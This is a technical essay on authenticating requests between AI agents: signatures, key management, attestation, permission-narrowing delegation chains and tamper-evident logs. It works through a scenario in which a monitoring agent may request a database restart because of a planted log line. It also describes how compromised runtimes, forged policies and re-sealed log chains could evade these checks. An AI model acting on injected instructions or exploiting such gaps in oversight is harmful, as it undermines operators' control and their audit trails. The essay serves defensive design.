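The runtime should check the signature before the nonce. Otherwise anyone could fill the list of used nonces with junk, or send a forgery containing a genuine request's nonce so that the runtime refuses the genuine request.

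When a check fails, the runtime should not act on the request. It should also keep the text away from the model, because a rejected message may contain planted instructions. The log entry should include the time, the connection the message came through, the key identifier, the check that failed and a pointer to the saved message. The log should label the sender's name as a claim until the runtime has verified the signature, because otherwise an investigator may blame the monitoring agent for somebody else's forgery.

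The next step depends on the failure. A bad signature can mean that someone tampered with the request or that a library reformatted a date, and an engineer can usually find out which from the saved message. An expired request often means the queue is slow, and the monitoring agent can sign a new one if the database is still down. Refusing requests may keep the site offline while the agents resolve the problem.

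A repeated nonce is often harmless, because Ghumare notes that A2A explicitly allows an agent to deliver the same notification twice, and requests sent over unreliable networks can also arrive twice. If the whole message matches the earlier one, the runtime can return the earlier result and log the repeat without restarting anything. If the nonce matches but the content differs, and both signatures are valid, either the sender's software is faulty or someone else is using its key. A person needs to look at this immediately, and also at any correctly signed request for something the sender has no permission to do, which may be the first visible sign of a prompt injection.

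Saved messages can be a risk because they may contain passwords or customers' details. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* bars such information from logs unless it is required and properly protected. A practical arrangement is to keep the full messages in a store that few people can open and only the hashes in the general log.

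## Assigning and protecting the signing keys

The signature on the restart request identifies only a key, so the recovery agent's runtime looks up that key in a list of trusted keys to check who sent the request. Somebody has to decide whose key it is, keep everyone else from using it, and withdraw it if someone else does.

### What a key can stand for

The monitoring agent's November key could identify one running copy of the agent, the runtime that all its copies share, the company that operates the agent, or the engineer who started the work. The registration record specifies which one.

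The engineer's own key is a poor choice for signing the agent's requests, because an investigator could not tell them from the engineer's. In *MAGIQ* (2026), a design for governing groups of agents, the user creates a separate key pair for each agent. The user then signs the agent's public key along with its name, device and network address, so an investigator can trace the agent's key to a person. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard for signing agents' web requests, warns that a key tied to an individual lets websites track that person. An operator can address both concerns by giving the agent its own key and keeping the link to the engineer in an internal record.

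A key registered to an agent does not show that a language model took part, because an ordinary scripted program can use the same identity (*Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026).

### One key, twelve keys or thousands

If the shop's twelve agents all sign with one private key, an outsider can still hold the shop responsible for the restart request, but the shop cannot tell which agent to investigate. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a protocol that records how a person's authority passes from agent to agent. The protocol's first version has this weakness because the issuer of the record signs every step with its own key. A signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded the step, but not that the named agent took it. Dalugoda plans to add per-agent keys in the next version.

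A key per agent means twelve keys to register, guard and replace, which is manageable. A key per session means many more: if each agent starts 200 sessions a day, the shop will issue 876,000 keys a year. At about a kilobyte each, their certificates take up less than a gigabyte, but the service issuing them has to be available whenever an agent starts, and its own key becomes the most valuable one to steal. In return, a stolen session key expires within hours, and an investigator can tie a request to a single run. A key per agent seems a sensible default, with session keys for the agents that can do the most damage.

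Separate keys help only if the runtimes are separate too. If all twelve agents run in one process that can read all twelve keys, anyone who takes over that process can sign as any of them.

### Keeping the key away from the model

The private key should stay in the runtime or, better, in a separate signing service, and never enter a prompt. Even if the key never enters a prompt, a model that can run commands could follow a planted instruction to print the file that contains it. Dalugoda bars private keys from source code, configuration files and environment variables (settings that a program reads from its surroundings). The keys belong in a secrets manager or in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing its keys.

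*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work across organisations, gives the agent's own code only a reference to the key, so the code can request a signature but cannot read the key. For the restart request, the runtime would send the recipient, task and content to the signing service. The service could confirm which runtime is calling and itself add the sender's name, the time and the nonce, then sign the result and log it.

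Such a service still signs whatever the runtime submits, including a needless restart prompted by a planted log line. The operator can add simple rules, such as a ban on deletions and a limit of three restarts an hour. These limit the damage but can't block a harmful request that complies with them.

When the signing service is separate from the runtime, an attacker who controls the runtime can obtain signatures only while that access lasts and cannot steal the key. If the attacker could not reach the service's log, the operator also has a complete list of what the key signed.

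### Registering, replacing and withdrawing keys

A trust registry is the list where checkers look up keys and their owners. Before adding the monitoring agent's key, whoever runs the registry should have the agent's runtime sign a fresh random number to show that it holds the private key. They should also confirm that the person submitting the key is authorized to act for the agent's operator. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the owner, operator, permitted tools, model and runtime, among other things. An investigator can use these details to find out what system was using a key on a given night.

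The registry needs as much protection as the keys. *MemLineage* (2026), a system that signs entries in agents' memory, relies on its registry to keep out anyone who has not registered a key. Someone who can edit the registry can list their own key under the monitoring agent's name without stealing the agent's key. Requiring two people to approve each change to the registry would make this harder.

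Rotation is the routine replacement of keys. Meunier and Major have operators publish the new key next to the old one and remove the old one when it expires. This works well for live requests, but an auditor checking a three-year-old signature will no longer find the key. The operator therefore needs an archive of old keys that shows when each one was valid. For a similar reason, *Authorization Architectures* separates retiring an agent from deleting its entry.

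Revocation withdraws a key early, usually because someone may have stolen it. Meunier and Major's draft has no mechanism for this. The operator can only remove the key from its published directory and wait for checkers to fetch the new version. The draft's sample directory lets checkers keep a copy for 24 hours, so the recovery agent could accept forged requests for almost a day after the removal. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy, but a thief with the private key can sign new requests. Checkers that refreshed their copies every five minutes would reject a removed key much sooner, but each would make 288 fetches a day.

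Some designs revoke keys automatically. In *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), when a monitoring system detects a compromised agent, it triggers code on a shared ledger that replaces the agent's keys or deactivates its identity. *InterSAGE* also revokes the credentials of every agent that received authority from the compromised one. Automatic revocation stops an attack quickly, but a false alarm could disable all the shop's repair agents during an outage.

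### A stolen key

Suppose the genuine restart took place on Tuesday 10 November. On 16 November a thief copies the monitoring agent's key, and from then on can sign any request and put any date on it. The operator notices on 20 November and revokes the key. Rejecting everything the key ever signed would discard good evidence, but trusting everything dated before 16 November would mean accepting backdated forgeries.

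A trusted timestamp distinguishes the two. The recovery agent's runtime hashes the request together with its signature and sends only the hash to an outside timestamping authority, so the authority never sees the request. The authority signs the hash together with the current time and returns the result. This proves that the signed request existed by that time, though it may be older.

| Date in the request | Outside timestamp | What an auditor can conclude |
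|---|---|---|
| 10 November | 10 November | Credible. The thief did not yet have the key. |
| 10 November | None | Doubtful. The thief could have written it on 18 November and backdated it. |
| 10 November | 23 November | Doubtful. It may be genuine, but the timestamp came after the theft. |
| 18 November | 18 November | Doubtful. Either the agent or the thief could have signed it. |

Other evidence can rescue a doubtful record, such as a matching entry in the signing service's log.

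The operator often knows when it noticed the theft but not when the theft happened. If the thief took the key from a backup made on 5 November, even the genuine restart falls into the doubtful period. A cautious auditor would start that period at the last moment when the operator can show the key was safe.

An operator that regrets a request has a motive to falsely claim that its signing key was stolen. Two companies can reduce this motive by agreeing in advance that the sender is responsible for every request that arrives before the sender reports its key stolen. The timestamping authority should be independent of both companies, and a second authority protects against the failure of the first.

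### Tying a key to measured software

Hardware attestation can help show what software used a key, which even careful protection of the key does not. Many server processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter from outside. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. When the program loads, the hardware hashes its code to produce a hash called the measurement. The program can then request an attestation, which contains the measurement and some data supplied by the program. The platform signs the attestation with a key that traces back to the chip maker or cloud provider. A checker verifies that signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the software it expects.

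To tie a signing key to its code, the program creates the key pair inside the TEE and includes the public key in the attestation. If the code never releases the private key, later signatures with that key must come from that code.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for packaging this kind of evidence about AI agents. OPAQUE, a security company, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would govern the specification. The sample record in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, an early draft, contains the software's measurement, a hash of the policy in force, the number of tool calls, a hash of their transcript and a public key. The recovery agent's operator could use such a record to confirm that the monitoring agent's key belonged to an approved runtime with an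 approved policy on restarts. An auditor would also need the transcript, because the record holds only its hash.

Siddique (2026), OPAQUE's platform chief, acknowledges several limits in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*. An attestation shows which policy the software loaded, but not that it was the right one. It offers less protection against someone with physical access to the machine. The TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with a device that cost under $1,000. The current software for producing TRACE records covers only calls that pass through its gateway. A record could show that the restart call passed the policy check, but not what the database did next.

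Attestation gives no evidence that the model judged the situation well. The TRACE sample has a field for a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), but a TEE can measure weights only if it loads them. When the model runs on another company's servers, the attested code shows only which service the runtime called. The same weights can also produce a sensible request one night and a harmful one the next, depending on what is in the server logs. *AI Identity* (2026) points out more generally that a TEE runs whatever code it receives and cannot verify that the intent behind the code was legitimate.

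Jin and colleagues' experiment shows that attestation can prove a safety filter ran on an agent's answers even when the filter works poorly. The attestation exposed all 210 of their attempts to tamper with the filter's code, the attestation or the answer, but the filter missed 46% of the unsafe examples. Running inside the TEE slowed the agent and its filters by 25% to 38%. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $1,680 a year instead of $91. That price seems reasonable for an agent that can take down a live database, but high for one that only reads logs.

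### Records that must last for years

To check an old request, an auditor needs the message, its signature, the timestamp, the key's revocation history and the registry entry as it stood at the time. If the record includes an attestation, the operator should also keep the software that produced the measurement, because otherwise nobody can find out what the hash refers to.

The signature algorithm also has to last. A signature in ML-DSA-65, the middle of ML-DSA's three strengths, takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. Web requests have less room than logs do for a signature this large. RFC 9421 puts signatures in a header, where an ML-DSA-65 signature becomes 4,412 characters of text, so two of them would exceed the limit of about 8 kilobytes that some web servers place on headers.

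To reduce overhead, the operator can sign each request with Ed25519 and obtain one ML-DSA timestamp a day over a hash that covers all the day's records. Someone who breaks Ed25519 in 2036 could then forge a signature but not a timestamp from 2026. The operator has to obtain a new timestamp, covering both the records and the old timestamp, before ML-DSA or the hash function weakens.

The Linux Foundation quotes the chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute as saying the institute is contributing post-quantum protection to TRACE, so that records stay trustworthy for as long as operators must keep them. The public key in the v0.1 sample is still an elliptic-curve key, which a large quantum computer could break.

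Older RSA keys are at risk from ordinary computers too. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA challenge number. The public record had been 829 bits from 2020 until that month. According to the article, Weis said 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of data-centre GPUs. New systems normally use at least 2048 bits, and Ed25519 does not depend on factoring. An operator with an archive of 1024-bit signatures should have the archive timestamped now, while forgery is still expensive.

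### How many agents sign their requests

Few widely used agents signed their requests at the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found request signing in only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. They did not test the products, so they could have missed an agent that signs requests without documenting it. The finding concerns requests to websites. Six of the 30 agents supported A2A, but the index gives no count of agents that sign requests to each other.

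The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page describes the situation on 31 December 2025, and other companies have started signing requests since then. In May 2026, Google added instructions for checking its agents' signatures, and its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some of their requests are signed. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, a vendor's list, says that the browser in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore signs requests by default.

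According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, each of that agent's signed requests names chatgpt.com as its source. A website can therefore attribute a request to OpenAI's service, but it would need OpenAI's records to identify the user or session behind it.

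## Tracing a request back through several agents

The signature on the restart request shows that the monitoring agent sent it, but not whether the engineer authorised a restart. The request is the last of three messages. The recovery agent never received the first two, the engineer's instruction and the monitoring agent's assignment, neither of which mentions a restart.

An investigator needs the request's lineage, its recorded links back through earlier requests to the one that started the work. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for federal agencies, sets three conditions for an unbroken chain. A human must start it, the recipient of each link must be the sender of the next, and each link must contain a hash of the one before. The parent hash in the restart request meets the last condition.

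A complete chain can still pass on far too much authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that OAuth token exchange, a standard way for one program to act on another's behalf, can record who acted for whom but does not itself reduce the permissions at each step. The monitoring agent could therefore hold every permission the engineer has, even if the record shows exactly how it got them.

### Prompts that carry their permissions

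*Protecting Context and Prompts*, which Mohan Rajagopalan and Vinay Rao published in February 2026, combines the record with a limit on permissions. Its authenticated prompt has five parts:

P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

σ = Sign( H(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), K_agent )

The policy lists what the prompt permits, σ is the signature, and K_agent is the private key of the agent that created the prompt. The signature covers the policy, so nobody can loosen the policy in transit without being noticed.

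When an agent's runtime derives a new prompt from one it received, it copies in the identifier, text and signature of both the received prompt (the parent) and the prompt that started the work (the root). A second model can then use the root's text to score how far the latest request has drifted from the original instruction. Rajagopalan and Rao treat that score as advisory.

A policy consists of a set of allowed resources A, a set of denied resources D, and constraints C, such as read-only access or a rate limit. The runtime combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

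A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org

D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org

C_child = the strictest of C_parent, C_tool and C_org

The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears in every set, and ∪ merges the sets. A resource is therefore available only if all three policies allow it, and a single denial blocks it. An agent can also add its own limits when it passes work on.

### Three derivations

Suppose the engineer's root prompt covers four resources, and company policy bars agents from the customer backups. The permissions might then develop like this:

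| Prompt | Policy added at this step | Allowed afterwards | Denied afterwards | Restarts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root: the engineer's instruction | None | server-logs, orders-db, payments-db, search-index | customer-backups | 3 |
| First derivation: the monitoring agent's assignment | Allow server-logs, orders-db, search-index and customer-backups; deny payments-db; 2 restarts | server-logs, orders-db, search-index | customer-backups, payments-db | 2 |
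| Second derivation: the request to the recovery agent | Allow orders-db and payments-db; 5 restarts | orders-db | customer-backups, payments-db | 2 |
| Third derivation: the call to the restart tool | Allow orders-db, payments-db and search-index; 4 restarts | orders-db | customer-backups, payments-db | 2 |

In the first derivation, the orchestrating agent tries to allow the customer backups, but this has no effect because the root did not allow them. In the second, the monitoring agent also asks for the payments database, perhaps because of a planted log line, but the earlier denial still applies. This call can therefore restart only one database, although the restart tool accepts any of three.

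In this example, the rule also gives restart authority to an agent that reads untrusted text all day. The monitoring agent only needs to read logs, but its assignment has to include the orders database because it cannot pass on a permission that its own prompt lacks. The operator can reduce the risk by having the restart tool accept calls only from the recovery agent, or the monitoring agent can report the fault to the orchestrating agent, which then requests the restart itself.

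### Why permissions can only shrink

Write π(P) for the set of actions that prompt P permits. An action belongs to π(P) if its resource is in A and not in D, and the action satisfies C. Combining P with another policy can remove resources from A, add resources to D or tighten C. None of these changes can add an action to π(P), so the child's permissions are always a subset of the parent's. Repeating the argument along the chain gives

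π(P3) ⊆ π(P2) ⊆ π(P1) ⊆ π(P0)

where P0 is the root and P3 is the tool call. This is the first of Rajagopalan and Rao's four theorems. The second is that a denied resource stays denied in every later prompt, because D never loses a member. It follows that no later prompt can reach anything the root denies, which is the fourth theorem. The third theorem caps the length of the chain: each derivation adds one to a counter, and the checker rejects a prompt whose count is too high.

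The proofs assume that every runtime follows the rule. If an attacker takes over the monitoring agent's runtime, they can write a policy that allows access to the payments database and sign it with the agent's genuine key. The recovery agent's runtime then derives its tool call from this false policy. *Protecting Context and Prompts* sets out a checking algorithm in which the code guarding the tool verifies the call's signature and combines the call's policy with those of the tool and the organisation, but does not compare it with the policies of earlier prompts. The checker still enforces the ban on customer backups because it fetches company policy itself, but the ban on the payments database is lost because it existed only in the orchestrating agent's assignment.

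Adding a check of the parent's signature, as one of the paper's illustrated scenarios does, would not stop this attack, because the signature on the false policy is genuine. The checker has to obtain the earlier policies and confirm that each is no broader than the one before it. *AgentCap* (2026), a later design, works this way. Its checker goes from the last link back to the root. At each link, it verifies the signature, compares the permissions with a saved copy of the parent's limits, and looks for a revocation.

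### What the prompt carries and what only the log holds

Rajagopalan and Rao describe the lineage in an authenticated prompt as self-contained, but the fields they list are not enough to verify it. The parent's signature covers its text, identifier, parent link, policy and metadata. The child carries only the parent's text, identifier and signature, so a checker cannot recompute the hash that the parent's signature covers. The root has the same problem, because its policy and metadata are also missing. The listed fields also do not name the agent that signed the parent, so the checker cannot tell which public key to use.

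Prompts in the middle of the chain are missing from the record. The restart tool's call carries fields from the root and from its parent, the monitoring agent's request, but nothing from the orchestrating agent's assignment, which introduced the ban on the payments database. After ten derivations, eight of the earlier prompts would be missing. The design leaves them out deliberately to keep each prompt to no more than about three times its basic size, however long the chain becomes.

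An auditor needs a log that holds every signed prompt in full. Each prompt contains a copy of its parent's signature, and its own signature covers that copy. If someone produces the orchestrating agent's assignment, the auditor can therefore confirm that the monitoring agent's request refers to it. If the assignment is missing from the log, the auditor cannot reconstruct it from the other prompts.

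The other option is to send the whole chain with each message. *AIP* (2026) has each agent append a signed block to a single token, and a block that would widen the permissions fails verification. Size is rarely an obstacle. Dalugoda estimates that a ten-step token in the HDP protocol is 4 to 8 kilobytes, which fits easily in the body of a message, though perhaps not in a web header. Privacy is a bigger concern, because every agent along the way can read the engineer's instruction and every step since, including agents that belong to other companies.

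A chain of permissions also does not show which information prompted a request. *Authorization Architectures* recommends keeping two separate graphs, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where content came from. The log lines that led the monitoring agent to ask for a restart belong in the second graph. The hash chain that Rajagopalan and Rao propose for an agent's memory covers part of that graph. The review also notes that delegation can branch and merge. An authenticated prompt can record only one parent, so if the monitoring agent acts on two engineers' instructions at once, its runtime has to leave one of them out.

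### Who signs for the engineer

In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, the agent signs the root prompt with its own key. At the shop, the orchestrating agent's runtime would attach a policy to the instruction the engineer typed and sign the result. The signature proves only that the runtime reported the instruction, not that the engineer gave it. A compromised runtime could invent an instruction, and every later link would still verify. The engineer could also deny giving a genuine instruction, and the signature could not disprove the denial.

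The root policy needs the same scrutiny as the text. The runtime builds the policy from the engineer's permissions, company rules and any limits the engineer has stated. If the engineer is allowed to delete databases, the root prompt may permit that too unless a rule or stated limit forbids it, even though the engineer asked only for the site to stay up.

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), a companion paper, describes a central service that issues a temporary key pair for each user's session after login. This ties the request to a login, which is better evidence than an agent's own report. An outside auditor still has to trust the company that runs the service, because it could issue a key in the engineer's name to an impostor.

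| Key that signs the root | What the signature supports | Who could still fake the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's key | The agent's runtime reported this instruction | Anyone who controls the runtime |
| A session key from the operator's service | The instruction came from a session in the engineer's name | Anyone who controls the service or has the engineer's login |
| The engineer's own key, on a separate device | The holder of that key approved this text and policy | Anyone who steals the key or tricks the engineer into signing |

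If the shop may have to prove the engineer's approval to another company, the engineer should sign with a key that neither the agents nor the operator can use. The device should show a policy that a person can read in a few seconds, such as "restart orders-db, at most twice an hour, until 08:00". A signature on just "keep the site running" would not settle whether the engineer had approved restarts. Asking the engineer to sign each restart would mean phoning them at 02:14, so one signature per shift seems a reasonable compromise.

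### What the tests show

*Protecting Context and Prompts* reports 100% detection across six attack categories, no false positives and 1.8% overhead. The categories are planted instructions, disguised commands, gradual drift from the original request, false entries in an agent's memory, chains of individually harmless tool calls, and replay. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the design extends. He and Rao do not say how many attacks or harmless requests they tried, and they promise appendices with the full evaluation if a venue accepts the paper. These figures are not enough evidence to justify relying on the design.

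The paper's explanation for one category is also doubtful. It credits signature checking with stopping planted instructions, but if the model obeys one, the request it then makes still carries a valid signature, so only the policy can block it. *Authenticated Workflows* acknowledges this by classifying prompt injection as an attack that policy stops.

That paper reports 174 test cases, with every attack caught and no false positives. The cases come from 18 variants of 11 attack patterns, which Rajagopalan and Rao repeated with different agent frameworks and settings, for an average of almost ten cases per variant. They class ten of the 11 patterns as attacks that policy blocks, and only one as an attack that the cryptography rules out. The perfect score therefore mostly shows that the designers' policies stopped attacks they had chosen themselves. It is little evidence of how well the system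 would protect an organization that writes its own policies and faces attacks chosen by others.

The tests also leave out attacks between agents, the category that matters most here. Rajagopalan and Rao list eight kinds of attack and implemented tests for six. For attacks between agents, they rely on a proof that compromising one checkpoint does not weaken the others. The monitoring agent's false policy would not require compromising a checkpoint, since each one could work correctly and still accept it.

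The speed measurements are more useful. On an ordinary eight-core machine, signing took about 0.10 milliseconds and verification 0.09. A full policy check stayed under one millisecond. Checks that used a language model added 150 to 500 milliseconds, so scoring every request for drift would take far longer than signing it.

Rajagopalan and Rao say writing policies is the design's biggest limitation, because the system enforces whatever policy it receives, even one that omits something important. They also say the system does not verify intent or prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds.

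### A signed record of each step

Dalugoda's HDP, the Human Delegation Provenance Protocol, concentrates on recording what the person asked for and how each agent interpreted it. For the restart, an HDP token would contain:

- a header with the token's identifier, its issue and expiry times, and the session;
- the engineer's identity, which can be an internal code instead of a name;
- the scope, which includes the engineer's request, ideally in the engineer's own words, and can list tools and resources;
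- a chain with one entry per step, giving the agent, the time and a summary of what it did or meant to do;
- a signature over everything except the chain.

Each entry in the chain has a signature that covers the original signature and all earlier entries. Anyone who alters, reorders or removes an entry in the middle breaks the signatures that follow. An auditor can read "keep the site running" beside the monitoring agent's "orders database not responding, request restart" and see where the task changed.

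An auditor can check the token offline with only the issuer's 32-byte public key. Dalugoda estimates that checking ten steps takes under two milliseconds. Adding a step is less convenient because each agent must get the issuer's signature before passing work on. The issuer may be the engineer or a company system acting for the engineer. If it is a company system, the root has the same weakness as one signed with a session key.

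Dalugoda (2026) acknowledges in the October revision of the specification, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, that the record can be incomplete. The orchestrating agent can hide what the monitoring agent did by presenting an earlier copy of the token, which lacks the later entries but still verifies. An agent can also hand over work without adding an entry. The summaries are only as reliable as whoever writes them, so Dalugoda recommends that a gateway or similar component outside the agent's control record the steps where possible.

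Recording a step under the wrong token is harder to notice. If two engineers have each authorised repairs to the orders database, the recovery agent might restart it for one but record the restart under the other's token. Both tokens' scopes cover the restart and all the signatures verify, so the record attributes the restart to the wrong engineer.

HDP does not narrow permissions from step to step. It also lists tools and resources separately, so if a token lists "read" and "restart" next to "server-logs" and "orders-db", a reader cannot tell from it which tool the engineer allowed on which resource. Dalugoda plans to link the two lists in the next version.

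### Expiry or a revocation registry

The engineer may want to withdraw an instruction while agents are still acting on it. In HDP's original design, tokens expired after 24 hours by default and worked only in the session that created them. Dalugoda suggested lifetimes of minutes where more security was needed. Expiry requires no central service, but if an engineer changed their mind after an hour, the agents could still have a valid token for another 23 hours.

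*Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP)* (Haberkamp, 2026) proposes a registry of revoked tokens. The person who starts the work signs the first token, and each agent signs the narrower token it gives to the next. When somebody revokes a token, the registry also revokes every token derived from it. Agents check the registry every five seconds by default, and if they cannot reach it, they must stop acting unless the token allows a grace period. An engineer can therefore halt the work almost at once. But without a grace period, a network fault that cuts off both a database and the registry would also prevent a recovery agent from repairing the database.

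IPP shares a difficulty with authenticated prompts. The receiver must check for itself that each token is no broader than its parent, but Haberkamp's rules for deriving a token call for only the parent's identifier, so the receiver has to get the parent from somewhere else. IPP also requires every token to contain a seal signed with Haberkamp's own key. Agents check the seal against a public key on her website, so a company that adopts the protocol would depend on one outside party.

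The October revision of HDP removed expiry from access decisions. Dalugoda now forbids services from granting or refusing a request on the basis of a token, because a second access control system gives attackers another target. The expiry time remains in the token for auditors. The published software still followed the previous revision when the new one came out, so builders should check which version they are installing.

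| | Authenticated prompts | HDP (October 2026) | IPP (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key that signs the root | The agent's | The issuer's | The person's |
| Key that signs later steps | Each agent's | The issuer's | Each agent's |
| Permissions along the chain | Can only shrink | None granted; the token is a record | Can only shrink |
| History in the message | Parts of the root and the parent | Every recorded step | The parent's identifier and actions under the current token |

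HDP and IPP are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has adopted neither, so they are likely to change. A company that already uses capability certificates (signed permissions that one program can narrow and pass to another) may not need a separate token. Dalugoda considers the certificates a better record of the authority each agent used, because the service that receives them can keep the whole chain and no agent can delete a link from that service's log. The certificates don't normally show what the engineer asked for or how each agent understood it, but one certificate format, UCAN, has a signed metadata field where agents could add both.

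## Keeping a log that shows edits and gaps

An auditor who wants every prompt behind the restart has to get most of them from a log, and the company that keeps the log may have a reason to change it. Signatures do not stop the recovery agent's operator from deleting a request or from rewriting and re-signing its own entries. A hash chain exposes careless changes, but an operator that recomputes the later hashes can hide a change unless someone outside its control holds a small piece of the log, often a single hash.

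### Four entries in a chain

Suppose the recovery agent's log for that night has four entries:

- e1: the restart request arrives
- e2: the runtime calls the restart tool
- e3: a database warning reports the loss of 300 unsaved orders
- e4: the recovery agent reports that the site is back

For each entry, the runtime hashes the entry together with the hash before it:

c1 = H(c0 ‖ e1)

c2 = H(c1 ‖ e2)

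c3 = H(c2 ‖ e3)

c4 = H(c3 ‖ e4)

The starting value c0 is usually a row of zeros. Each line of the log stores an entry, the previous hash and its own hash. The latest hash, c4, is the head of the chain and depends on all four entries. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described this kind of linking in 1991 as a way to stop a timestamping service from backdating documents.

Now suppose the operator wants to hide the lost orders.

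| What the operator does | What a checker finds in the file | What exposes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Edits e3 to say 3 orders | The hash of c2 and e3 no longer equals the stored c3 | The file itself, to anyone who checks it |
| Deletes e3 | The line for e4 gives c3 as the previous hash, but the line above it ends in c2 | The file itself, to anyone who checks it |
| Cuts off e3 and e4 | Two entries with valid links | Somebody else's note that the log had four entries, or their copy of c3 or c4 |
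| Edits e3, then recomputes c3 and c4 | Four entries with valid links | Somebody else's copy of the old c3 or c4 |
| Never records e3 | Three entries with valid links | A separate record of the warning, such as the database's own log |

A builder should assume that an operator who alters the log to deceive will also recompute the later hashes, since this requires no secret and takes about a second for a million entries.

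An outside copy protects only the entries that precede it. A copy of c2 would not reveal the changes in the table. Gomes Marques (2026), in *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents*, recommends fixing the log in time at least once a day, and hourly for companies under certain incident-reporting rules. A recovery agent that accepts 50 requests a second writes at least 180,000 entries in an hour, and its operator can rewrite any of them until the next copy goes out. It seems sensible to send an extra copy straight after any action as serious as a restart.

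Signing each entry, or adding a MAC, stops anyone without the key from rebuilding the chain. In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey extended this protection to entries written before an intruder takes full control of the machine. After each entry, the machine replaces its MAC key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one. An intruder who arrives at entry 500 finds the current key but cannot compute earlier keys from it, and so cannot forge the first 499 entries, although anyone who kept the first key still can.

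### What Asqav and halo-record can show

Asqav and halo-record are open-source packages that record each of an agent's actions in a hash chain. Their authors seem to disagree about whether the chain reveals omissions. Help Net Security's *Asqav* quotes the package's author, João André Gomes Marques, as saying that if someone tries to omit a record, "the chain breaks and verification fails". The documentation of Brian Kuan's *halo-record* warns that an operator can delete a bad day's records and re-seal the chain, or never write a record at all, and the chain will still look consistent.

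Gomes Marques is right when someone removes an entry from the middle of the log and can't re-sign the later ones. Asqav signs every entry, so this covers an outsider who gets into the log storage, and also the operator if an independent company does the signing. An operator that holds the key can re-sign everything, but then the trusted timestamps on the new entries will be later than the times written in them. This evidence is only as reliable as the timestamping authority, and the draft standard for Asqav's records allows the issuer to run its own.

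Kuan is right about everything else, and Gomes Marques now agrees. In his draft of 31 August, Gomes Marques acknowledges that a chain looks the same whether someone left an action out or the action never happened, and that a log with its end cut off is still a valid chain. Asqav's published test cases include a log with a missing action, which passes verification, as it should.

The halo-record documentation overstates what a chain held by the operator can prove. It says the chain proves that nobody has edited or reordered the entries, but an operator who can delete a bad day and re-seal the chain can also edit that day and re-seal it. Two readers raised this objection with brian_kuan in *Show HN*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News. He agreed with one of them that the protection depends on publishing the log promptly, which halo-record does by sending out the latest hash on a schedule.

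Some omissions are accidental. If Asqav's signing service fails, the draft requires the next signed entry to state how many actions went unsigned and when the outage began and ended. This helps an honest operator explain a gap, but it doesn't stop a dishonest one from leaving out the count. A stricter option is to refuse any action that the system cannot record. For the shop, a fault in the logging software could then keep the database down.

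### Logs that only look like chains

A log can have a hash on every line without being a hash chain. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) presents a system for managing the files that steer coding agents and describes its audit log as hash-chained. In the explanation and published pseudocode, however, each line has a hash of its own content, shortened to 16 characters, but does not include the hash of the previous line.

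A checker following that pseudocode would detect an edited entry whose hash no longer matches, but not a deleted or reordered one. Anyone who edits an entry can recompute its hash to avoid detection. Madatha tested tampering with installed files, tool permissions and shell commands, but not with the log. The paper states that its local controls guard against accidental corruption, not against an attacker with privileged access to the machine. Unless the software does more than the pseudocode, each entry also needs a field for the previous entry's hash.

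A builder can test any such tool in a few minutes on a copy of the log. Deleting a middle line should make the verifier fail. The builder then restores that line and deletes the last one. If the verifier passes, the tool needs an outside copy of the head before anyone can rely on it.

### A chain for an agent's memory

Rajagopalan and Rao apply the same idea to what an agent remembers. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, authenticated context means the conversation history, intermediate results and workflow state that the runtime stores between steps, which is different from the context window. After each tool call or model response, the runtime computes

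H_(n+1) = SHA256( H_n ‖ σ_invocation ‖ result )

where H_n is the hash of the previous state, σ_invocation is the agent's signature on the request for that step, and the result is whatever the tool or model returned. Suppose an attacker inserts "the engineer has approved all restarts" into the monitoring agent's history. The recomputed hash no longer matches the stored one. To invent a complete step, the attacker would also need the agent's signing key and, because tools sign their results, a tool's key.

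Each stored context belongs to one user or agent, and nobody else may update it. Rajagopalan and Rao also let a step require proof that an earlier step was completed. For example, the recovery agent's runtime could block a database restart unless the context contains a signed record that a backup has finished.

A valid chain does not prove that the history is complete or free of tampering. Someone with access to the stored history can remove the last few steps without any key, and the design has no rule for keeping H_n outside the operator's control. A planted log line that arrives in a genuine tool result also enters the chain as a valid step. The design therefore goes too far in treating a valid chain as equivalent to the absence of tampering and in listing a complete audit record among its goals.

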